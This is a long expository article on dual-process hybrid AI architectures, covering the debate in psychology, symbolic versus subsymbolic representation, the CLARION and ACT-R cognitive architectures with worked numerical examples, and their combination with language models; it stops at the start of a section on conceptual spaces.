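# Dual-process hybrid architectures: combining subsymbolic and symbolic knowledge in AI systems

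## Dual-process theory, symbols and subsymbolic representation

A dual-process hybrid architecture is a design for an artificial intelligence (AI) system with a fast component and a slow one. The fast component answers by association or similarity, treating a new case like the old cases that resemble it. The slow component works step by step, usually by applying rules to explicit statements. A controller accepts the fast answer, retries, or calls the slow component. The design draws on psychologists' long-standing distinction between intuition and deliberate reasoning, and on a long debate among AI researchers over whether to build intelligence from logical statements or from neural networks, which store what they learn as numbers.

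The slow component needs a declarative layer, a part of the system that holds knowledge as statements which people or programs can read, combine, check and change. Traditionally, people write these statements by hand, which is laborious and requires them to foresee what the system will need to know. Neural networks learn a great deal from data, but in a form that nobody can simply read. Designers might be able to build the declarative layer from the kind of representations networks use, provided that people can interpret them. Whether this would work depends on what a declarative layer has to do, which the vocabulary of dual-process theory, where most discussions start, tends to obscure.

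### Two kinds of thinking

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 in total, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Nearly everyone new to the puzzle first thinks of ten cents. According to the essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, no experimental manipulation has yet made people start from another number, such as eight or thirteen cents. Ten cents is wrong because the bat would then cost $1.10, for a total of $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, then x + (x + 1) = 1.10, so x = 0.05, or five cents.

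Dual-process theory holds that intuitive answers and deliberate reasoning come from different kinds of mental process. Daniel Kahneman made it famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), where he called them System 1 and System 2, labels coined by the psychologist Keith Stanovich. In Kahneman's account, System 1 handles 2 + 2, while 17 × 24 requires System 2.

An older version of dual-process theory, from Steven Sloman's *The empirical case for two systems of reasoning* (1996), is the closest to AI. It describes one system as associative, because its computations follow similarity and closeness in time, and the other as rule-based, because it operates on symbolic structures with logical content and variables. The two can produce contradictory answers to the same problem at once, and Sloman took people's belief in both answers as evidence that there are two systems. *How Do We Tell an Association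 From a Rule?* (Gigerenzer and Regier, 1996) argued that the distinction was too loose and suggested tightening it with explicit models of both kinds of processing, which anyone who builds a hybrid system has to supply anyway.

Evans and Stanovich (2013) gave a much simpler account in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*. They replaced the word "system", which suggests two separate parts of the brain, with Type 1 and Type 2 processing. A Type 1 process is autonomous, meaning that it runs whenever its trigger appears, and it makes little demand on working memory, the small store in which people hold what they are currently thinking about. Type 2 processing needs working memory and is characterized by cognitive decoupling, the ability to keep suppositions separate from beliefs. For example, someone can imagine knocking an apple out of a tree with a stone without believing that the apple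 has fallen. Evans and Stanovich treated the other features usually listed for Type 2 processing (slow, conscious, rule-based, correct) as correlates, which often accompany it but do not define it.

Dual-process theorists' best evidence concerns belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion sounds true. In 1983 Evans, Barston and Pollard asked people whether the conclusions of short arguments followed from the premises. People accepted 89% of valid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 56% of valid ones with unbelievable conclusions. They accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions and 10% of those with unbelievable ones. These results show that logic and belief both influence the answer, but a single process could weigh both, as Evans and Stanovich concede. Later experiments provide stronger evidence for two processes. When experimenters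 hurried people or made them hold something else in memory, logical accuracy fell and belief bias rose. If the extra load had only made the task harder, we would expect more guessing, which would have weakened both influences.

### Symbols and subsymbols

None of this specifies how either kind of process stores knowledge. The standard text on that question is *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988). Connectionism is the study of cognition through neural networks.

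In Smolensky's usage, a symbol is a token that refers to something, as the word "dog" does, and that a program manipulates discretely by copying it, matching it or putting it into a formula. A symbolic representation stores knowledge in such tokens, combined by rules of syntax, as in logic or a computer program. A subsymbol is a smaller element, the activity of one unit in a network. A network typically uses a pattern over many units to represent what a symbolic program would represent with one token, and each unit takes part in many patterns. In the model of English past tenses that Smolensky used as his example, the verb "go" is a large pattern over features of sound that nobody thinks about when conjugating a verb, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness".

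The computation differs as well. If unit i has activity a(i), and the connection from i to j has weight w(i,j), then i contributes the product w(i,j) × a(i) to unit j. In the large class of models that Smolensky called quasilinear, unit j adds up these contributions and passes the sum through a nonlinear function f:

a(j) = f( Σᵢ w(i,j) × a(i) )

The network's knowledge is in its weights, which a learning rule adjusts from examples. The program has no line stating that the past tense of "go" is "went", though the network may well produce "went".

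Smolensky then assigned each format to its own machine in the mind. A *conscious rule interpreter* follows explicit instructions one after another, as a physics student does with a method from a textbook. An *intuitive processor* handles perception, fluent speech, practised movement and the hunches of experts, which make up most of what people do. Smolensky rejected the view, generally assumed by AI researchers, that the intuitive processor also runs on rules, only unconsciously. He hypothesised that it is a network whose behaviour has no description in everyday concepts that is at once complete, formal and precise. Even McCarthy (1987), a founder of the logical approach to AI, wrote in *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* that the idea of a subsymbolic level was plausible enough to explore, and he found the conjecture that the symbolic level is not self-sufficient more interesting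 still.

If Smolensky was right, a declarative layer extracted from an ordinary network will always be an approximation of that network. An approximation can still be useful, but its error should be measured. Designers can also avoid the problem, because his hypothesis concerns networks that learn whatever patterns suit the task, and a network can instead be forced to use named patterns.

### Four distinctions that run together

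Fast versus slow, implicit versus explicit, procedural versus declarative, and subsymbolic versus symbolic are four different distinctions, though writers on hybrid systems often treat them as one.

"Fast" and "slow" describe how long a process takes. "Implicit" and "explicit" describe whether the person, or in a machine some other part of the system, can inspect and report the knowledge in use. Procedural knowledge is knowing how to do something, and declarative knowledge is knowing that something is so. "Subsymbolic" and "symbolic" describe the format in which knowledge is stored.

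Cases that cross these lines are easy to find. A database lookup is fast, but it is also symbolic and declarative. Smolensky's physics student works slowly and explicitly with symbols, yet follows a procedure. A skilled typist's procedural knowledge is largely implicit, but typing always starts with an intention to type. Such crossings are routine in current AI. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, uses "System 2" for large language models, which produce text one token at a time, and "System 1" for smaller, specialised models that return a decision in one or a few passes. He puts the smaller models at 10 to 70 milliseconds per decision and language models at half a second to five seconds. Both are neural networks, so his distinction is about speed and cost rather than symbolic and subsymbolic representation.

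In *Dual-process theories, cognitive architectures, and hybrid neural-symbolic models*, Ron Sun objects to researchers who assign all declarative knowledge, with its complex representations, to System 2 and leave System 1 with procedures and simple learning. He thinks the relation between the procedural/declarative distinction and the System 1/System 2 distinction would need its own article or book. His own architecture, CLARION, treats the two distinctions as separate. Sun also denies that intuition is always faster. His simulations of human data suggest that implicit processes are generally faster than explicit ones for procedural knowledge. This generally doesn't hold for declarative knowledge. For example, an insight can come after a long period of incubation that the thinker is unaware of.

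So "System 2" refers to slow, careful reasoning, not to a format for representing knowledge. A system can reason this way without a declarative layer, and consulting a declarative layer can take only a millisecond.

### What the critics deny

Most psychological objections to dual-process theory dispute that these properties occur together. In *Two Is Not Always Better Than One* (2009), Keren and Schul argued that two-system theories are conceptually unclear and rest on inadequate evidence, and that each system's supposed defining features do not reliably occur together. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer (2011) noted that six independent either-or features give 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations, while a strict two-system theory allows only two. They also argued that intuition and deliberation both follow rules, so one kind of process might account for both.

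Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Insidious Number Two*, made a similar case using the four features of consciousness, efficiency, intentionality and controllability. They wrote that nobody has shown that these features correlate, and that there are good reasons to think they do not. One of their counterexamples is the bat-and-ball problem. The answer "ten cents" is uncontrollable, which should make it Type 1, but it comes only to someone who intends to solve the problem, and intention is a Type 2 feature.

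Evans and Stanovich accept much of this criticism. They agree that the labels have multiplied needlessly, that many of the features are vague, and that intuition sometimes gives the right answer and reflection a biased one. But on hard and unfamiliar problems, they still expect correct answers to go with Type 2 processing. They argue that a theory of two types needs only one property that distinguishes them, and they have proposed one. On the question of rules, they reply that any process a computer can model follows rules in some sense, so following rules does not settle whether the mechanisms are distinct.

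Melnikoff and Bargh reply that a defining feature which correlates with nothing yields no predictions. They add that the theory's defenders still rely on the old list of features, describing Type 1 processes as fast and undemanding in the same 2013 article that was supposed to reject the association, and again in later papers. The second criticism is correct, but the first is too strong, because the defining feature yields a prediction without the rest of the list. If Type 2 processing needs working memory, then filling working memory should impair it and leave the intuitive response in place, as the belief-bias experiments found. The remaining theory is modest. It supports a division between processes that need working memory and processes that do not, but it does not justify inferring that a fast process is associative, or that a slow one is symbolic or correct.

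Other critics doubt that the two systems are separate. The working-memory essay points out that people work out 17 × 24 by chaining steps that are themselves automatic, such as 10 × 24 = 240, and holding the intermediate results in mind. On this view, Type 2 reasoning is largely a way of organising Type 1 operations. *Neurosymbolic Systems of Perception and Cognition* (Latapie, Kilic and colleagues, 2022) argues that knowledge at every level of abstraction, from perception to planning, contains both symbolic and subsymbolic information, and that high and low levels differ mainly in their attention mechanisms. If this is right, an architecture that puts all its symbols at the high levels and all its subsymbolic representations at the low levels is a poor model of the mind.

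### What an engineer can keep

A hybrid architecture may still be a good design. The engineering case for it is that symbolic and subsymbolic representations have different faults, which would be true even if every dual-process theory of the human mind were false.

Smolensky explained the strengths of explicit rules by asking why science and law use them. Many people can access a written rule, different people can check whether a conclusion follows from it, and a novice with little experience of the subject can apply it. Much the same properties are desirable in a machine whose decisions must be justified. Symbols can also be combined, so a program given the statements "every dog is a mammal" and "Rex is a dog" can derive that Rex is a mammal, even though nobody entered that fact. However, Smolensky reported that AI systems built on the rule hypothesis seemed too brittle to match human experts,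 and that putting experts' knowledge into rules looked impractical in areas such as common sense.

Networks learn by adjusting their weights to examples, so nobody has to write the rules down. They generalise because inputs with similar patterns tend to get similar outputs, which also means that a little noise usually does little damage. Sun lists extrapolation, abstraction and explanation among their weaknesses, along with a tendency to forget old learning while acquiring new. Some of that list is now dated. Roitman describes language models as excelling at open-ended problems that call for deliberation, and it is no longer safe to assume that networks cannot reason. The criticism about explanation still applies, because a network's right answer does not by itself provide a statement that somebody could check or correct.

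The psychologists' dispute over correlated features also matters less in a built system. Whether fast processes in people tend to be associative is an empirical question, but in a machine the designers choose to make the fast component associative. The open question is whether the two components together perform better than either alone, and with what drawbacks. If the psychological theory is wrong, engineers can no longer cite human cognition as evidence that two is the right number of components or that the boundary belongs where textbooks draw it. Stanovich now works with three levels, having split Type 2 processing into an algorithmic level, which carries out the reasoning and suppresses the intuitive response, and a reflective level, which initiates the override.

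Sun argues that modelling a hybrid system on the structure of the human mind gives its design a more principled basis. Designers can combine networks and symbols in many ways, and many of these look ad hoc to him. He also expects systems modelled on the mind to be easier for people to understand and communicate with. That may be true, but he presents it only as likely and reports no test. He grants that not everyone aims for psychological realism, least of all people building near-term applications.

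### Five requirements for a declarative layer

The word "symbolic" specifies a representation's format, but whether the representation can serve as a declarative layer depends on what that format lets a system do. It is more useful to list the properties that make statements worth having and then see which representations have them. Five properties are enough for this purpose. Philosophers worked out four of them while arguing about whether neural networks could have beliefs or thoughts at all, and the fifth comes from the early days of AI.

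William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon set out three assumptions that ordinary people make when they explain one another's behaviour by beliefs in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990). They called these assumptions, taken together, *propositional modularity*. A proposition is what follows the word "that" in "Henry believes that the keys are in the refrigerator".

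On this view, beliefs are separable, so a person can forget where they put their keys without losing the rest of what they know. An item in a declarative layer is *separable* if one can identify, add or remove it without changing the others.

We can also identify beliefs by their meaning. An item is *readable* if a person can say what it represents and that description is accurate, including for cases nobody looked at when writing it.

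Beliefs also cause behaviour. Suppose Alice goes to her office, believing that she can send her e-mail from there and that her assistant will be there to talk to. Either belief could explain the trip, but it makes sense to ask which one caused it. An item is *causally used* if the system's behaviour depends on it in the way its meaning would lead one to expect. This is the easiest requirement to fake, and people fake it too. In a task by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and participants must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is A and 7, but only about one person in ten finds it. Many choose A and 3, apparently because the rule mentions them. Evans and Stanovich recount that when these people were asked why, they justified their choice by the logic of the task. If they chose the cards because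 the rule mentions them, their explanations were readable but had little to do with the choice.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon meant their three properties as a test that certain networks would fail. They trained a small network to judge sixteen propositions true or false, including that dogs have fur, and then trained a second network on the same sixteen plus one more. They could not find a part of either network that was the belief that dogs have fur, because each weight helped to encode many propositions. They concluded that if human memory works this way, people have no beliefs as common sense conceives them. The test can still be used by someone who rejects that conclusion. Their argument relied chiefly on weights and single units, and a pattern of activity across many units might pass the test even if weights and single units fail it.

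The fourth requirement, composability, comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and cognitive architecture*. They observed that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Symbols explain this because both thoughts contain the same parts in different positions, and the mind's operations respond to the positions. A network that merely associates "John", "love" and "girl" cannot distinguish the two thoughts. An item is *composable* if it can enter larger statements in different roles, keep its meaning there, and let the system draw inferences from the form of the whole. Smolensky and others replied that vectors can also encode such structure, but nobody in the dispute denied that a reasoning system needs it.

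John McCarthy had stated the last requirement three decades earlier, in *Programs with Common Sense* (1959). He proposed a program, the *advice taker*, whose behaviour a user could improve just by telling it things. Its knowledge would consist of sentences in a formal language. If it was told that it was at a desk at home, that the car was also at home, and that its goal was to be at the airport, it would deduce that it should walk to the car and drive. A user could give it new information without reprogramming it or knowing much about its previous state, and it would act on the consequences. An item is *editable* in this sense if changing it changes what the system concludes and does. The change must reach everything that depends on the item and nothing else, which is the harder condition to meet. An edit does not count if the system repeats the new fact when asked but still reasons from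 the old one.

The requirements are partly independent. A printed explanation may be readable without being causally used, while a unit deep inside a network may be causally used but unreadable. A list of named concepts may meet the first three requirements but be unable to express relations between things. Hand-written logic does well on all five by construction, as long as the program actually runs on it, but getting the knowledge into it is difficult.

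In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers calls for the same kind of reading of AI systems in general. He argues that researchers who study the internal mechanisms of networks should aim to describe them in terms of propositional attitudes, meaning beliefs, desires and degrees of confidence directed at propositions. The central challenge he sets is *thought logging*, which means recording all of a system's relevant attitudes over time. A list of the concepts active at a given moment is not enough, because "door" and "open" may both be active in a system that believes the door is open, in one that wants it open, and in one that is only working out what would happen if it were. Evans and Stanovich treat the ability to keep such states apart as central to Type 2 processing, and a declarative layer that mixed them up would cause its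 reasoner to treat suppositions as facts.

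## CLARION and ACT-R: explicit and implicit knowledge in one architecture

A cognitive architecture is a computer model of the whole mind, on which researchers build models of particular tasks. *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) surveyed 84 architectures and found that most of those begun after 2000 were hybrids. CLARION and ACT-R appear in most lists of cognitive architectures, and they treat subsymbolic knowledge differently. CLARION, which Ron Sun's group has developed since the 1990s, stores much of its knowledge twice, as explicit rules and as neural network weights. ACT-R, mainly the work of John Anderson and Christian Lebiere at Carnegie Mellon University, stores each fact as a symbolic item with numbers attached. Researchers have also run other designs within both architectures, including Dual-PECCS, which checks the results of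 a similarity search against an ontology.

CLARION is based on an idea Sun described in 1994, that cognition runs on two levels with different mechanisms and knowledge that "overlaps substantially". In *Dual-process theories, cognitive architectures, and hybrid neural-symbolic models*, he calls this the dual representation hypothesis. Storing the same knowledge twice takes extra resources, and Sun explains why a mind would do it with the synergy hypothesis, that the levels complement each other and so can do better together than either would alone.

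### Four subsystems on two levels

CLARION has four subsystems. The action-centred subsystem holds procedural knowledge and selects actions. The non-action-centred subsystem holds declarative knowledge, both general facts and memories of particular episodes, and reasons with it, usually to support action. The motivational subsystem contains drives, such as hunger or the wish for achievement, and the goals that serve them. The metacognitive subsystem regulates the other three. For example, it selects the current goal and calculates the reward for an action from how far it satisfied the active drives.

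Each subsystem has an explicit top level and an implicit bottom level, so CLARION can hold explicit procedures, such as a rule for steering, and implicit facts, such as an association between two concepts.

Chunks connect the levels. At the top level, a chunk is a single node that stands for a concept and can appear in rules. At the bottom level, the same concept is a set of microfeature nodes, each for one value on a dimension such as colour or size. Activating the node for "swan" activates the microfeatures for white, large and long-necked, and these partly activate the node for "goose", which shares some of them. A system with no rule about geese can therefore apply its rules about swans to geese.

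### From a successful action to a rule

The name CLARION stands for Connectionist Learning with Adaptive Rule Induction ON-line, which describes how the action-centred subsystem learns. *A Bottom-Up Model of Skill Learning* (Sun, Merrill and Peterson, 1998) sets out the subsystem's learning cycle. The program observes the current state x. The network at the bottom level computes a value Q(x,a) for every possible action a, and the rules at the top level that match x propose actions. The program combines the values and proposals to choose an action, performs it, and observes the new state y and any reward r. It then updates the network and the rules.

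Q(x,a) is an estimate of all the reward that will follow from taking action a in state x, with a discount factor γ for each step of delay. The network learns by shrinking this difference:

r + γ maxᵦ Q(y,b) − Q(x,a)

The first two terms together are the estimate after acting, when the reward and the new state are known, and the last term is the estimate before acting. A positive difference means the action turned out better than expected.

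To combine the levels, the program computes a weighted sum for each action:

value(a) = w₁ × v(a) + w₂ × Q(x,a)

Here v(a) is 1 if a rule recommends action a and 0 otherwise. The program then picks an action at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(value(a)/α), so when α is small it nearly always picks the action with the highest value.

CLARION derives its rules from its network's successes. Most theories of skill, including ACT-R's, propose the opposite order, in which people first learn explicit facts and then turn them into habits through practice. Sun and his co-authors pointed to experiments in which people learned to control a system without being able to state the rules they used, and to others in which explicit knowledge developed later than skill. They wanted a model that could start with no explicit knowledge.

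In a toy version of CLARION's minefield task, a network steers a submarine using the distance of the nearest mine (near, middle or far) and its direction (left, ahead or right). When a mine is near and straight ahead, the network assigns a value of 0.5 to turning left, 0.3 to turning right and 0.1 to going straight on. The submarine turns left, gets no immediate reward, and reaches a position where the best action has a value of 0.9. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the estimate after acting is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is 0.31 more than 0.5. If the threshold for success is 0.2 and no existing rule covers the case, the program adds a new rule: if a mine is near and ahead, turn left.

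This rule fits exactly one situation. To find out whether it should be broader or narrower, the program counts positive matches (PM), the times when the condition held, the submarine took the action and the result was good, and negative matches (NM), when the result was bad. It compares two conditions A and B for the same action by their information gain:

IG(A,B) = log₂[(PM(A) + 1) / (PM(A) + NM(A) + 2)] − log₂[(PM(B) + 1) / (PM(B) + NM(B) + 2)]

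Each bracket is a success rate, and the added 1 and 2 stop a single lucky result from counting as 100%. Suppose turning left has worked 7 times out of 8 when a mine is near and ahead. The adjusted rate is 8/10 = 0.8. Across all situations, turning left has worked 19 times out of 38, an adjusted rate of 20/40 = 0.5. The rule's information gain over this "match-all" rule is log₂(0.8/0.5) = 0.68, so the rule passes if the threshold is 0.5.

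The program may broaden a successful rule. It also keeps counts for slight variations of each rule. The variation that adds middle-distance mines has worked 15 times out of 16, for an adjusted rate of 16/18 = 0.89. This is higher than 0.8, so the condition becomes "near or middle distance, and ahead". The program then resets the counts and sets aside any narrower rules that the new one covers, in case it needs them again.

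Suppose the broader rule works only 4 times out of the next 8, with every success at near distance and every failure at middle distance. Its rate of 5/10 is no better than the rate for turning left anywhere, while the near-only version has a rate of 5/6 = 0.83, so the program shrinks the rule. If shrinking would leave a condition that no input can match, the program deletes the rule.

The network changes gradually, whereas the program adds or revises a rule all at once. This difference is useful when later training disturbs the network. Suppose a rule recommends turning left, but the network now gives 0.7 to turning right and still gives 0.5 to turning left. Slusarz and Sun (2001), in *The Interaction of Explicit and Implicit Learning*, used weights of 0.2 for the rules and 0.8 for the network, with α at 0.01. Turning left then scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60, and turning right scores 0.8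 × 0.7 = 0.56. The gap of 0.04 makes the submarine e⁴, or about 55, times as likely to turn left, so the rule corrects the network's choice. If the network preferred turning right by more than 0.25, turning right would score higher despite the rule.

CLARION can also learn top-down. When an instructor gives it a rule, it can act on the rule at once and use it to train the network. Sun (2025), in *Enhancing Computational Cognitive Architectures with LLMs*, describes this training as reinforcement learning in which the top level rewards the network for agreeing with the rule. After enough practice, the network should give the same answer without the rule.

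### Comparing CLARION with people

In the full minefield task, people sat at a simulated instrument panel. Seven sonar gauges covered the arc from 45 degrees left to 45 degrees right and showed circles that grew as mines came closer. Other gauges showed the remaining fuel and the target's range and bearing. Sun, Merrill and Peterson reported that CLARION's behaviour matched the human data "in several respects".

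Slusarz and Sun's simulations allow a closer comparison. They modelled an experiment by Stanley and colleagues (1989) in which people ran an imaginary sugar factory by choosing one of 12 sizes of workforce, W. Production, P, also had 12 levels and followed a law that nobody told them:

P = 2W − P₁ + N

P₁ was the previous production level, and N was random noise of −1, 0 or 1. The aim was to keep production at a target level, and any result within one level of the target counted as a success. Another version replaced the factory with a simulated person whose manner ranged from "very rude" to "loving". Each group had 12 to 31 people, who did 200 trials in blocks of ten. One group had to explain their thinking after every block. Another saw twelve correct pairs of inputs and outputs, and a third learned the simple rule of choosing the level halfway between current production and the target.

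Slusarz and Sun simulated these conditions by changing the model's top level. For the group that explained its thinking, they raised the threshold for deleting rules from 0.15 to 0.35, so that the model discarded poor rules sooner and tried others. For the instructed groups, they put the examples or the simple rule directly into the top level. The table shows the average number of successes per block of ten.

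| Group | Factory, people | Factory, CLARION | Person, people | Person, CLARION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.97 | 2.28 | 2.85 | 2.61 |
| Explained their thinking | 2.57 | 2.95 | 3.75 | 4.19 |
| Saw twelve examples | 4.63 | 4.09 | 5.33 | 5.43 |
| Learned the simple rule | 4.00 | 4.07 | 5.91 | 5.07 |

CLARION fits the human data well. It improves in the same conditions as people do, and its largest error is 0.84, for the simple rule in the person version. In that version, people did better with the rule than with the examples, while CLARION did better with the examples.

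The improvements are doubtful evidence of synergy, although Slusarz and Sun interpret them that way. Any model that can store rules should improve when someone gives it correct answers to store. In this task, the top level also tested a fixed list of formulas instead of extracting its rules from the network. One of the formulas, P = aW + cP₁, becomes the true law (without the noise) when a is 2 and c is −1.

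The simple rule is also almost perfect. The halfway point between P₁ and the target T is (P₁ + T)/2, and substituting it into the law gives P = T + N, which is always within one level of the target. When P₁ + T is odd, the halfway point must be rounded, but two trials in three still succeed. A program that just followed the rule would therefore average at least 6.7 successes per block. CLARION had the same rule but averaged only 4.07 and 5.07, because the network mostly determined its choices. The two levels together thus did worse than the top level could have done alone. This is a strength in a model of people, who also failed to follow the rule consistently, but it would be a serious fault in an engineered system.

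More explicit thinking does not always help people, either. In an experiment by Berry and Broadbent (1988), participants interacted with a simulated person whose manner was usually two levels below their input. In the easy version, it depended on the latest input, and in the hard version, on the one before. Telling people to search for the pattern improved performance on the easy version but worsened it on the hard version, relative to control groups. Once people learned which input mattered, both groups beat their controls. Slusarz and Sun simulate the instruction to search by giving more weight to the top, explicit level. A fixed pair of weights cannot be right for both versions, because the best balance depends on whether the explicit level is likely to find the rule.

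*The Interaction of the Explicit and the Implicit in Skill Learning* (Sun, Slusarz and Terry, 2005) extended the case for bottom-up learning and synergy. All this work concerns procedural skill.

Sun holds that implicit processes are not always faster than explicit ones. For declarative knowledge, he bases this on the model of incubation and insight that he and Sébastien Hélie published in 2010. As Sun summarises it, explicit processes first gather and analyse information about the problem and pass it to the implicit level. Implicit processes work on it until an idea emerges, and explicit processes then check the idea. If it fails, the information returns to the implicit level and the cycle repeats.

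A single pass through a network may be quick, but the model does not specify how many passes an idea will take, and every failed check adds another round. Implicit declarative processing can therefore easily take longer than applying a known explicit rule. Explicit thinking is also involved from the start, not only when an intuitive answer needs correcting. In a system built on this design, a short time limit would cut off the kind of intuition that the model is meant to explain.

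### Numbers attached to symbols

ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought—Rational) has declarative and procedural memories too, but both are symbolic. Declarative memory consists of chunks, which in ACT-R are small records with labelled slots, such as one for a country and one for its capital. Procedural memory consists of productions, or if-then rules. Buffers hold the chunks in current use. At each step, ACT-R fires one production whose conditions match the buffers' contents, and that production changes those contents.

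The subsymbolic part of ACT-R is a set of quantities that determine which chunk or production the system uses, and how quickly. The most important one for memory is base-level activation:

B = ln( Σⱼ tⱼ^(−d) )

The sum runs over every past use of the chunk, tⱼ is the time since use j, and d is a decay rate that modellers usually set to 0.5. Frequent and recent use both raise B. The full activation A adds a term for how closely the chunk is linked to what is in the buffers, plus noise. The chance of retrieving the chunk is 1 / (1 + e^((τ−A)/s)), where τ is a threshold and s reflects the amount of noise. A successful retrieval takes F × e^(−A) seconds, where F is a scaling constant.

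Suppose a chunk records that a meeting is in room 12, and the system has used it 4, 25 and 100 seconds ago. With d at 0.5, each use contributes one divided by the square root of its age:

B = ln(1/2 + 1/5 + 1/10) = ln 0.8 = −0.22

If we ignore context and set τ = −1, s = 0.25 and F = 1, the chance of retrieval is 1 / (1 + e^(−3.1)), or about 96%, and retrieval takes e^0.22 = 1.25 seconds. If ten minutes pass without another use, the ages become 604, 625 and 700 seconds, B falls to −2.13, and the chance of retrieval drops to about 1%.

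The chunk's content remains "room 12" throughout. Activation affects whether and how fast the system can use the statement, but it carries none of the statement's meaning. In CLARION, the network has its own version of the content and can act on it without the rule. Only CLARION's networks are subsymbolic in Smolensky's sense, so calling both architectures hybrids hides a large difference. The review *Cognitive algorithms and systems of episodic memory, semantic memory and their learnings* (2026) identifies learning as the fundamental difference, because a network in CLARION acquires implicit knowledge that becomes the basis of declarative knowledge, and ACT-R has no counterpart to this.

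### What the second copy buys and costs

CLARION's second copy lets a system act from practice and still have knowledge that can be inspected. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) argues that this resolves a trade-off between flexible deliberation and practised execution, which takes little computation. Agents built on language models often store workflows that have succeeded before, but the review compares these only to CLARION's explicit side. To match the whole design, an agent would also have to run a stored workflow with little computation, estimate whether it applies, and fall back on something else when the workflow is unsafe or the situation is unfamiliar.

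As a declarative layer, CLARION's rules are separable and readable. They only partly determine the system's decisions, because the network contributes to every decision and may outweigh them. The rules that the learning algorithm produces compose poorly because they have no variables and so cannot express a general relation between any two objects. Sun had already worked on networks for richer rules in 1992, though.

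The main difficulty is editing CLARION's knowledge, because deleting a rule leaves the matching habit in the network. If the network keeps choosing the action and the action keeps passing the success test, the extraction algorithm will write the rule again. To stop the behaviour, a modeller also has to retrain the network or change the reward. Editing is much simpler in ACT-R, where a modeller can correct a chunk in one place, though productions learned from the old chunk may still reflect it.

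Rule extraction also takes more work as the number of inputs grows. A new rule specifies one value for every input, and each expansion adds one value to one input. With ten inputs of five values each, a rule that should depend on only one input needs 9 × 4 = 36 expansions to cover every value of the other nine, and the program resets its counts after each expansion. This is manageable for a panel of gauges, but not for a camera image unless something else first reduces the image to a few meaningful inputs.

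Researchers have mostly tested CLARION on laboratory tasks: learning sequences and artificial grammars, controlling simulated processes, solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and crossing the minefield. Sun himself says that cognitive architectures need to go beyond such tasks. ACT-R has been applied more widely. It appears in more than 700 publications, some of which model driving and flying, and thousands of American schools use a mathematics tutor based on it. This success is evidence for attaching well-chosen numbers to symbolic rules, but it is little evidence either way about duplicate storage.

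### Joining the architectures to language models

Sun now thinks that CLARION's old three-layer networks are too small to hold people's vast implicit knowledge. He also lists CLARION's lack of natural language and limited interaction between levels as serious shortcomings, and he proposes large language models as the remedy. In *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?* (2024), he considers using these models for perception, conversation, movement, memory, or all implicit processes at once, and prefers the last option. A prompt from the explicit level then replaces top-down activation, and the model's output replaces bottom-up activation.

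In the 2025 paper, Sun specifies such a system in detail, with the levels exchanging content in ordinary language. He gives the example of an agent that is asked for a knife in an unfamiliar house. The action rules contain nothing relevant, and the language model beside them produces only the suggestion to think about it. The request goes through working memory to the non-action-centred subsystem, whose explicit knowledge also contains nothing relevant, but whose language model outputs a suggestion to try the kitchen. The agent goes there and repeats the process until it finds a knife. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the action model, and the system extracts a rule for next time. Sun provides worked illustrations of the design but reports no experiments on it.

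He places language models at the implicit level because, like human intuition, they absorb statistical patterns from a great deal of experience and produce answers without accessible reasons. He answers the objection that some models now reason very well by arguing that a trained logician's intuition can also be logical. The reply is fair, but if we accept it, little that a language model could do would count as explicit reasoning. His supporting claim that models have only limited symbolic abilities is out of date, so the better argument for an explicit level is still that people can inspect and correct its rules.

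Sun allows rules to be extracted from the language model either with the older statistical algorithm or by asking the model for them. Asking is much easier, but a rule that a model writes on request may not describe how it behaves. In the original algorithm, every rule begins as a record of an action that succeeded. The new design keeps the later steps of generalising, specialising and deleting rules according to their results, and these steps would be the main way to catch a plausible but false rule. Romero, Zimmerman and colleagues (2024), in *Synergistic Integration of Large Language Models and Cognitive Architectures for Robust AI*, had proposed a similar two-way design inspired by CLARION, as one of several options in an exploratory analysis.

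Killian and Sun (2025) have begun to implement the idea in *Rule Extraction from Large Language Models within the Clarion Cognitive Architecture*. Their system is meant to predict personality from essays. It uses Sentence-BERT, a fairly small language model that turns sentences into vectors, at the bottom level, and extracts rules about short sequences of words by sliding a window along the text. They described the experiments as ongoing and the gains in performance and explainability as potential. Such rules would be readable, but a link between a phrase and a personality trait is far from being a statement that a program could reason with.

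Work with ACT-R has mostly kept the architecture and the language model as separate programs. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) describes two examples. In one, Bajaj and colleagues use a language model to convert ordinary text into structured entities, relationships and attributes. ACT-R can then use these to reason by analogy, and people have much less knowledge to enter by hand. *COGENT* (2026), a system that simulates software users, borrows more loosely from ACT-R. It adopts the principle that specialised modules should exchange information through explicit representations, and applies it to five modules of its own.

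The other example, by Wu and colleagues, comes closer to CLARION's top-down learning because, in effect, an explicit model trained an implicit one. They gave the language model Llama-2 13B written traces of an ACT-R model's decisions in a manufacturing task, and trained a simple classifier on its internal activations to predict the expert decision. They then fine-tuned the language model with ACT-R's decisions as the targets. This approach has the same difficulty with editing. If someone corrects a chunk in the ACT-R model, the language model will keep making the old decisions until they retrain it.

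## Conceptual spaces: concepts as regions in a geometry

In CLARION, a rule about swans can apply to geese because the two concepts share microfeatures. The philosopher and cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors based a general theory of concepts on this kind of similarity. His *Conceptual Spaces* (2000) proposes a level of representation between neural networks and symbols, in which an object is a point in a space and a concept is a region. Similar objects lie close together, as they do in many networks, but each axis of the space is a quality that people can name. If the theory works, a declarative layer could consist of numbers and still be readable.

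### Dimensions, domains and distances

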